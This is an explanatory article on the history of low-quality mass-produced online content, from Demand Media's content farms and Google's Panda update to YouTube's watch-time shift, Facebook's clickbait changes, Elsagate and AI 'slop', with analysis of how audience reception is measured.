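# Low-quality AI content on online platforms, and the complaints about excess content that came before it

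## What people mean by low-quality content, and how its reception is measured

Low-quality online content is writing, video, music or imagery that someone makes cheaply and in bulk, usually to earn advertising money. Complaints about it became common around 2009, when companies such as Demand Media were commissioning articles in bulk to match what people typed into Google. Text and image generators came into wide use from 2022. The complaints then turned mostly to machine-made material, and English speakers settled on the word "slop" for it. People use the word for several different grievances, and the figures they cite to show that audiences love or hate slop measure different things, so the two sides often argue about different things.

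Complaints about excess content are much older than the internet. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* begins with the complaint in Ecclesiastes that there is no end to the making of books. It goes on to Grub Street, the London district where poor writers of the early 1700s produced pamphlets and hack journalism for anyone who would pay. Samuel Johnson, who had earned his early living in that trade, made the name a synonym for inferior work in his dictionary of 1755. By 1908 about 8,000 nickelodeons, storefront cinemas that charged five cents, were running films nonstop, and much of what they showed was rubbish. Wright, in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, adds the American penny papers, which filled their columns with items copied from one another and, in 1835, with a series in the New York Sun about bat-winged people on the moon. People who compile such lists already know what lasted,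 so it is weak evidence that rubbish turns into art when they can point to Defoe and Swift, who wrote for the Grub Street market, or to the nickelodeons, which helped to build the film industry. Pixel Envy's *‘Slop’ and ‘Content’* says of older media generally that audiences have forgotten a lot of the bad work, and that there was less of it to begin with.

### How platforms pay for attention and hand it out

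YouTube, Facebook and TikTok are free for most users. They sell their users' attention to advertisers, according to a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Video platforms typically charge an advertiser for each person who sees an ad. Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click on a link or a purchase.

Some platforms share the money with the people who upload. YouTube pays 55% of the net revenue from ads on ordinary videos. Ads on Shorts, its vertical videos of up to three minutes, run between clips, so YouTube pools the revenue, allocates it by share of views and pays each creator 45% of their allocation. In August 2026, YouTube (2026) reported over 3 million creators in its payment scheme and over 200 billion Shorts views a day. It also announced that new entrants would need 1,000 subscribers and either 8,000 hours of viewing in a year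 or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days, a higher threshold than before. Views and hours are totalled across a channel, so it can qualify with one good video or many poor ones.

Who gets attention depends on ranking. A search engine ranks pages against the words a user types, so a producer who wants the traffic must guess what users will search for. A ranked feed needs no query, because the platform orders posts by predicting what each user will click, watch or share. The Knight paper describes the same pipeline behind all the feeds it reviews. Software first picks hundreds to hundreds of thousands of candidates from everything the platform hosts. It then scores each candidate by how well a model predicts it will perform with that user, and finally assembles the feed, adding advertisements and spacing out posts by the same author.

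The score is mostly a forecast of engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A platform would presumably rather know whether people were glad to have seen a post, but it can't observe that for every post, as it can with clicks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes feeds that show what a user subscribed to, feeds that show what the user's contacts passed along, and feeds that choose purely by predicted engagement. Platforms have drifted towards prediction, and TikTok's main feed is the best-known example. In a purely predictive feed, a creator's following hardly matters because each post is shown to the users predicted to engage with it, so an unknown account with no reputation to lose can reach millions of people.

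### Why cheaper production brings more work and a lower average

Publishing is profitable when expected views multiplied by earnings per view exceed the production cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video earns $2 per thousand views. A video that costs $200 to make needs 100,000 views to break even, and one that costs 20 cents needs 100. If the cost falls from $200 to 20 cents, every idea expected to get between 100 and 100,000 views becomes profitable. Producers had previously left most of those ideas alone, often for good reason.

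Luck also gives producers a reason to make many videos, since they can't tell which one will take off. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of its views, and the most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as the account's median one. He also cites a 2016 attempt to predict retweets, in which knowing what a tweet said added almost nothing to knowing who had posted it. If each 20-cent video has one chance in a thousand of reaching a million people, $200 buys a thousand attempts and a 63% chance of at least one hit. Few people could expect those odds from a single $200 video. Producers therefore put less effort into each item as they make more of them.

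Adding weaker works lowers the average without making the good ones any worse. If 900 works that average 3 out of 10 join 100 that average 6, the overall average falls to 3.3, but the original 100 are as good as they were. Audiences lose only if they can no longer find those 100 or if the people who made them give up. This can happen without AI. Pixel Envy, using IMDb data, counts 4,100 films released in 1993 and 19,626 in 2023, and cameras and effects became far easier to get over that period. AI generators brought the cost of many kinds of work close to zero.

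### The word "slop"

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces "slop" from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s, then to rubbish in general. *Ask LLOG*, a 2026 discussion on the linguistics blog Language Log, found the word applied to bad reading as early as 1897, in a book review that complained that Americans, when not reading slop, read whatever London approved.

The internet sense of "slop" came out of forums, and its early uses all described material made without AI. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan, and the earliest use they found was in a post from February 2010. Over the next decade, posters there used the word for films and other entertainment that they found lazy and all alike. Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, traces the word's distant origin to "goyslop", an antisemitic 4chan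 joke from 2016 about processed and fast food. The 2010 post shows that the word was in use before then, though the joke may well have popularised "-slop" as a suffix, as in "Netflix slop" or "fantasyslop". By the early 2020s, YouTube viewers were also using the word for low-effort videos that barely entertained them.

By 2022, when image generators spread, people were starting to apply the word "slop" to AI content. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a Rolling Stone article of 27 January 2024 that glossed "synthetic information" as a fancy term for AI-generated slop. On 6 May 2024 a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" wrote on X that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, much as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email. Two days later the software developer Simon Willison took up the idea in *Slop is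 the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), writing that not all AI-generated content is slop, but that the word fits whatever is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was a travel guide on a Microsoft site that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as a sight not to miss. Willison did not claim to have coined the term, and told The Star's *First came spam, now with AI we've got slop* (2024) that he might have been quite late to it. In *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024), he recalled that before people had the word "spam", not everyone realised that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and he hoped "slop" would make people see unreviewed AI output the same way.

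The Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop" in June 2025. In December, The Economist made it word of the year, crediting the release of OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to Language Log's *Slop* (2025). Merriam-Webster also chose it that month, and the American Dialect Society voted it the 2025 word of the year on 9 January 2026. "AI slop" had been a nominee a year earlier, but by the time of the 2026 vote the word no longer needed "AI" in front of it, according to the American Name Society's *“Slop” is the American Dialect Society’s 2025 Word of the Year*.

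These definitions do not pick out the same things. Merriam-Webster's turns on the product: digital content of low quality, usually made in quantity with AI. Willison's turns on conduct, on whether anyone checked the work and whether the recipient wanted it. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, whose larger argument is that slop meets a real demand, doubt that any sharp boundary exists and offer three features that typical cases share:

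- Superficial competence: the work displays a skill that would take a person real training, with little substance or intent beneath it. An office memo has perfect grammar and no point. "Shrimp Jesus", a type of image that spread on Facebook, is photorealistic.
- Asymmetric effort: making it takes far less work than the same thing would take without AI, often no more than a short prompt.
- Mass producibility: it belongs to a system of production and distribution that can turn out any number of similar items, even when each one is meant for a single person.

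An AI video of a talking cat that someone searches for, watches and enjoys has the features of slop that Kommers and colleagues describe, but it isn't slop by Willison's test, because nobody pushed it on anyone. Read would leave AI out of the definition and apply the word to anything so fully optimised for its market that it has lost its character, though he concedes that this might make a hammer slop. The definition that best fits both the forum history and Willison's complaint is low-effort, mass-produced material pushed at people who did not ask for it, with "AI slop" meaning the part that a generative model made.

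### Four complaints

People who object to slop say that there is too much of it, that it is bad, that it deceives, and that it crowds out better work. They often make these complaints together. One Reddit user quoted by Li and Banks complained that AI videos had made it "basically impossible to find decent content with ACTUAL history", which is an objection to quantity, falsehood and displacement.

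Each of these complaints can apply without the others. One faked clip of a politician can mislead many people without noticeably adding to the volume of content. A large number of pleasant, honestly labelled songs would deceive nobody but might still reduce musicians' income. The complaints also need different evidence. Excess can be shown by people spending longer to find what they want, and poor quality by people rating the content lower, preferably without knowing who or what made it. Deception is measured by what viewers believe afterwards, and crowding out by changes in other makers' audiences and earnings. A disclosure label, a notice that AI made all or part of a work, addresses deception but does little about the other complaints.

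Li and Banks give a rough idea of which complaints are most common. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted the ideas in them, so one post could count under several headings. Complaints that the content was bad were by far the most common. Visual faults such as fused bodies and misspelled signs came up 108 times, cruelty and other moral offences in the scenes themselves 92 times, and plots that made no sense 63 times. Saturated feeds came up 43 times and factual distortion 39. Crowding out appears only as one worry within a group of 25 mentions of harm to society, which also includes effects on children's minds and the environment. Another 35 mentions were objections to the material because a machine had made it, regardless of how it looked, which fits none of the four kinds of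 complaint.

These counts can't represent the public, because most people who use the term "AI slop" on a forum already have an opinion of it. The forums also focused mainly on video and images, with little about text or music. Even so, 68 entries expressed enjoyment, sometimes with guilt.

### Four measures of reception

Merriam-Webster wrote of the slop of 2025, "People found it annoying, and people ate it up." Both claims can be true because they rest on different measurements.

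Exposure is how often a work appears in front of someone. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short starts to play or replay, even if the viewer swipes away immediately. In a ranked feed, exposure mostly reflects what the platform chose to show.

Consumption is whether people stay with a piece of content once it is in front of them, and for how long. YouTube separately counts "engaged views" for Shorts, which cover viewers who chose to continue watching, and bases creators' pay on that count. Economists would call this revealed preference (what people's behaviour shows they want), as opposed to stated preference (what they say they want).

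Surveys measure stated liking. In a post about its recommendation system, YouTube says that not all watch time is equal, and the engineer who wrote it recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company therefore surveys viewers and counts as "valued watchtime" only the time spent on videos that they rate four or five stars. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an experiment on Twitter's engagement-based ranking, also found a gap between behaviour and opinion, as users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. Stated liking can mislead too, since people may not admit in a survey to liking what they enjoy watching.

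Willingness to pay is the hardest of the four to measure on a free platform. Advertising revenue depends on what advertisers will pay for attention, so it doesn't measure what the audience would pay for the video. Tips and channel memberships come closer to measuring that. A YouTube Premium subscription shows that someone values YouTube, but the company divides the creators' share of the money according to watch time and views, so the subscription reveals little about what any one video was worth to the subscriber.

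Li and Banks describe a minute-long AI melodrama, with 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white one. The view count measures only exposure. Suppose a similar clip on Shorts starts playing 10 million times, viewers stay for 4 million of those plays, most of the people surveyed give it two stars, and nobody leaves a tip. The clip would do very well by exposure, fairly well by consumption, and poorly by stated liking, and it would show no willingness to pay. If the channel were in the payment scheme, its owner would be paid for the 4 million plays that viewers stayed for.

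## 2009–2012: Content farms and Google's ranking change

Critics called Demand Media, a company based in Santa Monica, California, a content farm. Content farms produce large numbers of cheap articles or videos, chosen to match searches or trends, and make their money from the ads beside them. Demand had rivals, such as Examiner.com and Associated Content (which Yahoo bought for over $100 million in 2010), but most of the debate was about Demand. When it started in 2006, it bought eHow, a how-to site that became its most successful, and eNom, an internet domain name registrar that still brought in over 40% of its revenue in 2009.

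### From a search to an article

Daniel Roth, whose October 2009 Wired article made Demand notorious, described in an interview for WNYC Studios how the company produced one title. Software picked out popular search terms that advertisers paid well to appear beside. It also checked how much material already existed, since a new page ranks more easily with little competition. The combination of "cake" and "butterfly" did well on all three measures. A second program then looked for longer searches containing both words and produced a string like "cake decorating, butterfly, free, how to make". Proofreaders, paid eight cents a headline, turned that into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". Demand listed the title on its website, where a freelancer could claim it and write the article for $15. A copy editor got $2.50 to edit it.

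The company estimated what a piece would earn before anyone made it, then kept the cost below that amount, according to Poynter (2009), the website of a journalism institute. In a 2010 overview for the site MediaShift, Shaver reported that the company's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, found that titles chosen this way earned 4.9 times as much advertising revenue as those its editors thought up.

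In late 2009 Demand was publishing about 4,000 items a day. By the second quarter of 2010 it was publishing over 5,700 a day from more than 10,000 freelancers, according to the share prospectus quoted in The Domains' *Demand Media Files for Its IPO Today* (2010). Demand usually paid about $15 for an article and $20 for a video, but only $3 for some short pieces.

Nicholas Spangler, a reporter laid off by the Miami Herald, spent a week writing for Demand and described the experience in the Columbia Journalism Review article *In Demand* (2010). His first piece, on the medicinal uses of an evergreen tree, took three hours. He spoke to no doctors and thought the piece might be wrong. He soon learned to choose easy topics and skimp on research, and finished an article on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes. Even so, he made only $360 for more than forty hours' work. Hayley Harrison, whom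 Demand presented as one of its best writers, had published around 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour when she pushed herself. Because the fee was flat, time spent on research, such as calling a doctor, lowered a writer's hourly pay.

### What one article earned

Demand Media IPO (2010), a blog by one of the company's freelancers, put the full upfront cost of a $15 article at about $20. It calculated from the prospectus that Demand's own sites earned about 1.2 cents per page view in the first half of 2010. At that rate, a $20 article earned back its cost after about 1,700 views.

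CJR reported that the company projected a return of $1.58 on every dollar it had spent on text in the third quarter of 2008. At that rate, a $20 article would bring in $31.60. That would take about 2,600 views, or between three and four a day for two years.

CJR's figure of $1.58 back per dollar is a simplification. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010) quotes a 58% internal rate of return, up to June 2010, from the prospectus. Demand Media's annual report for 2011, *DMD FY2011 10-K*, defines this rate as the annual discount rate at which the income from a batch of articles, less some running costs, equals the original outlay. A 58% rate means $1.58 back per dollar only if all the money arrives after exactly one year. The return is about $2.50 if the money all arrives after two years, and about $1.53 if it arrives evenly over two years. CJR's figure is therefore close enough for an article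 with steady traffic.

That quarter's results are weaker evidence about the business as a whole. Demand Media warned investors not to assume that articles from other quarters would do as well, and *Managing Greatness*, written by someone who worked for a competitor, suggested that the company may have chosen a flattering quarter. Demand lost $22 million in 2009, even though it spread the cost of its articles over five years. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) pointed out that this moved four-fifths of the cost into later accounts. Spreading the cost made sense only if readers kept coming for five years. About 60% of eHow's page views came from Google searches, so a change in Google's ranking could wipe out income that the company was counting on in later years.

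### The complaints of 2009–2010, and the defence

Roth's Wired article described an army of freelancers feverishly turning out slapdash videos and lists. Zeldman (2010) reprinted the passage in *Information Wants To Be Second-Rate*. Roth was milder on the radio, where he said that some of the articles were worthless, some were pretty good, and none were great.

Poynter (2010) collected several stronger objections. Richard MacManus, of the technology site ReadWriteWeb, warned in December 2009 that content farms would ruin search results for good material. The investor Paul Kedrosky tried to research a dishwasher and found page after page of generic, uninformative text. Michael Arrington, who ran TechCrunch, was more worried about producers. He called the new material "fast food content" and predicted a race to the bottom in which anyone who put time and effort into their work would go out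 of business. Jason Fry, a former Wall Street Journal columnist, wrote, "If you want to know how our profession ends, look at Demand Media."

Kedrosky was describing something that had happened to him, whereas Arrington was making a forecast ("We're not there yet"). Demand also did little that newspapers did. One of the freelancers' defenders, commenting on Shaver's overview, asked when a journalist had ever published "How to Identify an HDMI Cable". Roth said that the advertisers who bought keywords didn't want to be next to political or breaking news. The writer Clay Shirky gave CJR a better reason for journalists to worry. He said that companies like Demand would draw away the advertising that had paid for reporting, which they could do without publishing any news.

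The company's defenders argued that its articles answered questions people had asked. Spangler's favourite assignment was "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", a topic no newspaper would have thought of or could have afforded to cover. Demand's articles had at least been copy-edited, and Poynter also argued that worse things than eHow had clogged search results for years, including spam blogs and link farms, which are networks of sites that exist only to link to one another and so raise their ranking.

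This defence works for the pony ride but not for everything on eHow. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* found three eHow articles on how to apply for a credit card online, two of them with identical titles. A reader needs only one, and the others were most likely written to catch people who typed the same question with the words in a different order. The existence of worse pages on spam blogs also didn't help Kedrosky, who wanted a decent page about dishwashers.

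### Google's Panda change

On 24 February 2011, a month after Demand went public at a valuation of over $1 billion, Google changed its ranking in the United States. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) says the change, later known as Panda, would lower the rankings of sites that copied from others or were just not very useful, and raise those of sites with original reporting, research and analysis. The announcement didn't mention content farms by name. Google said the change noticeably affected the results for 11.8% of queries, or about one in eight.

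Google checked its ranking change against data from a browser extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their search results. It had not used this data in making the change, yet the change affected 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This gives real but limited support to Google's judgement, because people who install a blocking tool aren't typical searchers and the most-blocked sites should be the easiest to identify.

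eHow escaped at first. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported figures from Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, showing that its rival Mahalo had been hit and eHow had not. Demand said it saw no material net effect on its content business. According to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*, eHow actually gained visitors, because competing sites had fallen, including some of Demand's own. SEO Book, a search-marketing blog, guessed that eHow's older and better articles, neat design and well-known partners had made it look like a reputable site, so that Google could not demote it without also hitting sites that deserved their place.

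On 11 April, Singhal (2011), the Google engineer in charge of ranking, announced a second change, which extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and, where Google was confident enough, used data on which sites people blocked. The new signals affected only about 2% of American queries, but this time eHow fell. By August Google was applying Panda in other languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

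### How far Demand Media fell

Estimates of the damage that spring ranged from 12% to 66%, largely because they measured different things. SEO Book reproduced figures from the research firm Hitwise showing that the share of people leaving Google who went next to a site run by Demand Media fell 40%, from 0.57% in early January to 0.34% by 16 April. Demand Media itself reported a 20% fall in visits from search since Panda began, according to TLD Investors' *Demand Media Says Traffic to eHow.com Off 20%* (2011).

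Hitwise's figure covers all of Demand's sites, while the company's covers only eHow, which had escaped the February change. If, hypothetically, eHow supplied half of Demand's visits from Google, a 20% loss at eHow and a 60% loss at the other sites would reduce the total by 40%. A 60% loss was quite possible that spring, since Associated Content reportedly lost 61% of its Google traffic and Mahalo 78%. Hitwise also measured Demand's share of visits from Google, which would fall if Google sent more visitors to other sites, even if Demand's own visits held steady.

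*Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) reported the lowest figure, a 12% fall in eHow's page views. This figure also fits, because if 60% of the views came from Google and that part shrank by a fifth, the total would fall by 12%. The highest figure, 66%, was Sistrix's estimate of the drop in eHow's placement in search results, not in its visitors. Demand Media called that estimate "significantly overstated", according to Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*.

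Demand expected Google's changes to cost it 6% of its 2011 revenue, according to IBTimes' *Demand Media beats quarterly revenue forecasts*, but its third-quarter revenue rose to $78 million from $65 million a year earlier. By November, its shares had lost nearly 69% of their value since January. In October, it had told its writers that it was cutting eHow assignments. Freelancers who were used to choosing among tens of thousands of titles told Mangalindan that there were now about 500 a day, and sometimes 150. One of them got up at midnight to wait for new titles. eHow's audience was still shrinking two years later. Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that the site had 70.5 million American visitors in March 2011, between Google's two changes, and 46.3 million in September 2013.

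### Was the filter to blame?

In April 2011, Techdirt's *As Expected, Google's Changes Are Bleeding Demand Media & Other Content Farms* took the content farms' decline as proof of an argument the site had made a year earlier. Techdirt said the internet had always been full of rubbish, which had never mattered because people didn't see most of it. It blamed the problem on Google's filtering and said Google had now fixed it.

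If Techdirt was right, better ranking should have been enough to shrink the farms' audience, however many articles stayed online. That is roughly what happened to eHow. Its American audience fell by nearly a third between March 2011 and January 2012, to about 48 million, even though the site grew from about 1.4 million articles in mid-2010 to over 3 million by early 2012. Google deleted nothing from eHow, whereas YouTube would remove some AI-made video outright in 2026.

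These figures show how much traffic the farms lost, but they provide little evidence of how much searchers benefited. Most of the evidence for that comes from Google itself, including its report of positive responses from users. The first person to comment under Techdirt's article asked why the first page of Google's results was still covered in rubbish.

Techdirt also treated the filter and the volume of content as separate matters, though Google's ranking had largely produced the volume. Demand Media ordered articles because the ranking made them profitable, and it cut its orders after Google changed the ranking with its Panda update. Panda may not have been the only reason, since Demand Media also acknowledged in its annual report that good new topics might be hard to find with so much already on eHow. But if a filter can make rubbish unprofitable as well as hard to see, the case for filtering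 is even stronger than the one Techdirt made.

No filter is perfect. One that catches 99 of every 100 bad pages lets through 10,000 if there are a million, and 100,000 if there are ten million. Good pages may outrank these on a popular subject, but an obscure subject may have only bad pages. Filters can also demote good pages. When Google lowered eHow's ranking, the site's useful articles fell along with its poor ones. Site owners who thought Google had misjudged them could not ask for an exemption, because Singhal said there would be no manual exceptions.

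### Did the repair last?

The most thorough outside test came more than a decade later. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They repeated the searches about every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023.

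By then the source of revenue had changed, and many pages in the search results earned commission through affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader follows them to a shop and buys something. Such links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% of those from Bing, and 18% of those that a simple research search engine found in a fixed collection of popular web pages. Part of the gap between Google and the simple engine may arise because Google was better at finding reviews, which made up 54% of its results and 39% of the simple engine's. But on both Google and Bing, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average.

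The researchers then sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of the 45 from Google, seven were review farms, which published lists of products and pseudo-reviews in bulk, and four were plain spam. Only one specialised in testing products properly. Bing did worse, with nine review farms and 14 spam sites out of 62. The two sorters disagreed in a dozen cases about whether a site was a review farm or something better or worse, and gave the site the benefit of the doubt. Magazines were often hard to classify. Some had added a section of low-quality product lists to their real journalism, and these were the most common kind of newcomer among the top sites. Their reputations made them awkward to demote, as eHow's had in February 2011.

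Google's ranking updates worked, but usually only for a while. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the pages of their heaviest users dropped sharply after September 2022. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the period than at the start, so by that measure the answer to the question in the paper's title is no. But the vocabulary of the pages grew more repetitive on every search engine.

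Searches for product reviews are probably among the worst affected, because reviews can make so much money. The researchers also judged pages by features such as links and vocabulary, without asking searchers whether the pages had helped. A study that starts in 2022 can't show whether results were better or worse than in 2012. But it does count against Techdirt's belief that content farms were a temporary problem, because producers kept adjusting to each change Google made and Google had to keep making new ones.

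Later evidence is more limited. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated a set of searches after several months and found that only about 36% of the pages Google returned in October 2023 were still in the results in March 2024. Google completed three broad ranking updates and two spam updates during the study, but they made no large difference to the average quality of the sites it returned. That average could hide improvements for particular kinds of search.

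Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search traffic. The study also cites trade-press reports that, since that September, Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking service found altered results on 8% of the pages it collected. Bevendorff and colleagues also used automated software to gather their results, so anyone repeating their study will first have to check that Google is showing them the same results as everyone else.

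## 2012–2021: Clickbait and mass-produced video on ranked feeds

During the 2010s, complaints about cheaply made content spread from Google's results, which Panda had partly cleaned up, to YouTube and Facebook. Demand Media had needed people to type a question before it could sell advertising beside an answer. Ranked feeds show people content without a search, so producers only had to make something people would click on or keep watching. The complaints also became harder to interpret, because people had often clicked on the things they objected to. Kedrosky, by contrast, had looked for a decent page about dishwashers and failed to find one.

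### From views to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. From March 2012, they favoured videos that would lengthen a viewer's whole session, including time spent on later videos. In a post explaining the change, YouTube conceded that the old system had rewarded clicks over videos that held people's attention, and joked about thumbnails showing cleavage. Later that year it applied watch time to search results too, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. After these changes, makers gained little from videos that people clicked on but left after ten seconds.

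Some producers quickly responded by shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because it was rewarding the length of the viewing session and viewers tend to leave a video that drags.

Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 later that year, while the number of views fell. Softpedia thought total viewing time had also fallen, but YouTube said it had risen immediately. With viewing time per video up about 17%, the total would have grown only if views fell by less than 14%. YouTube told Business Insider, for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that watch time had since grown by 50%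 a year.

### Facebook's changes against clickbait

Facebook had a similar problem with headlines. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), which announced the company's first change to address this, defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got many clicks, so Facebook's ranking showed them to more people. Yet when the company surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

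Facebook began judging whether a link had disappointed people by how soon they came back to Facebook after clicking it and by how many of them went on to like, share or discuss the post.

Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) acknowledged in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that some Pages, the public profiles that publishers and businesses run on Facebook, still relied on clickbait. This time Facebook targeted the wording of headlines. Its staff sorted tens of thousands of them by whether they withheld essential information ("You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet") or exaggerated ("Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!"). Software then picked out phrases that were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook demoted links from Pages and websites that used them consistently.

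A publisher could avoid a list of clickbait phrases by using new ones, and a site that mixed clickbait with ordinary headlines might not count as a consistent offender. In 2017, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab, Facebook began judging individual posts and treating headlines that withheld information separately from those that exaggerated.

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would favour posts people were likely to discuss with their friends and show less from publishers and businesses. He warned Pages to expect less reach, especially if their posts drew few reactions or comments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described the feed's new goal as "more meaningful social interactions", and the company expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, according to Fortune (2018).

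Software can count comments much more easily than it can detect whether an exchange mattered to the people in it. The comments might come from friends answering a request for advice or from strangers furious about a post. Facebook said it would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but a post can provoke an argument without asking for comments. Mosseri also mentioned that live videos got six times as many interactions as ordinary ones, which was useful information for producers.

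### Children's videos built from keywords

YouTube's best-known scandal over mass-produced content involved videos for young children. *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, published by the writer and artist James Bridle in November 2017, described thousands of channels that combined whatever children were already watching. In one video, whose title began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs" and ended with "Nursery Rhymes", heads from Disney's *Aladdin* floated over mismatched bodies while a girl from a different film cried until they matched. Others were nastier, such as a counterfeit episode of *Peppa Pig* in which a dentist more or less tortured Peppa before she turned into a series of Iron Man robots.

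Producers wrote the titles for YouTube's software, which used them to place videos in search results and in the queue that plays next. They also joined nursery rhymes into compilations of an hour or more, which suit a parent who wants a break. Small children are more patient with long videos than other viewers, who tend to leave a video that drags, as YouTube had warned in 2012.

The audience was very large. Little Baby Bum, a conventional nursery-rhyme channel, had 13 billion views from only 515 videos, and a man who opened toy eggs on camera had nearly six billion from 4,426. BABYFUN TV, which made the video of the swapped heads, had only 170 subscribers. View counts may overstate how many people watched, because toddlers watch the same thing repeatedly and Bridle believed that bots were both making and watching many of the videos. Bridle also reported at least 17 million versions of the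 song "Finger Family", but that is probably the number of YouTube search results, as with the 10.4 million reported for "Peppa Pig", so it is a poor guide to how many versions existed.

A channel called Bounce Patrol made about one video a week with human actors and gave its videos titles very similar to the "Wrong Heads" title, so that title doesn't prove, as Bridle thought, that a machine made the video. Bridle is still right more generally that people who follow the search data closely enough end up making what a program would make, and that viewers can't tell which they are watching.

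According to *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019), the disturbing videos became known as "Elsagate" in 2017, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, but such channels had existed since 2014. The paper claims the videos accustom children to sexual material so that paedophiles can groom them, but advertising income is enough to explain why most of the videos were made.

*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure how common these videos were. The researchers used 4,797 videos labelled by reviewers to train software that told suitable videos from unsuitable ones with 84.3% accuracy. It flagged 1.1% of about 233,000 videos related to Elsagate searches and 0.5% of about 155,000 other children's videos. These are rough estimates, because the software was wrong about one time in six, too often to measure such small shares precisely.

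The researchers also simulated a toddler who started from a harmless search and clicked on suggestions at random. The simulated toddler had a 3.5% chance of reaching an unsuitable video within ten clicks. The researchers describe such an encounter as likely, which overstates the risk from a single session. Over 30 daily sessions, however, a child would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one unsuitable video, if each session carried the same independent risk.

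YouTube acted within weeks of Bridle's essay. On 22 November its vice-president Johanna Wright wrote in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week. Since June it had removed advertising from 3 million videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, and it was now removing it from another 500,000. Five days later the company said that in one week it had closed over 270 accounts, deleted over 150,000 videos and removed advertising from nearly 2 million more, according to Montgomery's *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*.

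These totals don't show how many keyword cartoons there were, because YouTube was also deleting videos of real children in distress. It closed Toy Freaks, a channel with over 8 million subscribers that showed a father's daughters screaming and vomiting. Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard had paused their advertising over reports of sexual comments beneath videos of children, according to VICE News' *YouTube kills ads on 50,000 channels as advertisers flee*. The problem had not shown up in YouTube's viewing figures, because children kept watching the videos.

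The purge was incomplete. Papadamou and colleagues collected videos a year later and found that YouTube had removed only 20.5% of those their reviewers judged disturbing. The disturbing videos had been online for an average of 942 days. The removal figure leaves out videos that YouTube had deleted before the researchers could collect them.

### Clickbait pages paid by Facebook and Google

In 2015 Facebook launched Instant Articles, which opened publishers' articles inside the Facebook app. Facebook kept 30% of the revenue from any advertisements it sold in them. Large American and European publishers soon lost interest because the payments were too low. In 2016 Facebook opened the programme to publishers worldwide, many of them in countries where the same payments were worth far more. Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology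 Review, that a clickbait operator in Myanmar could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary.

In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate media. A year after Instant Articles opened there, the number had fallen to two, and by 2018 it was zero. The timing fits Hao's argument that the payments caused the change, though their effect can't be separated from that of other changes on Facebook using only a ranking of ten sites.

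The operators hardly needed to write anything, whereas Demand Media had paid people to write and edit its articles. Cambodian operators shared spreadsheets of the most popular Facebook groups in 20 countries, and a tutorial showed how to find a viral YouTube video in any language and turn it into an article with an automated tool. Posting one article on several pages could as much as double the number of people who clicked. Many operators also ran Google's advertisements, so both Facebook and Google paid them.

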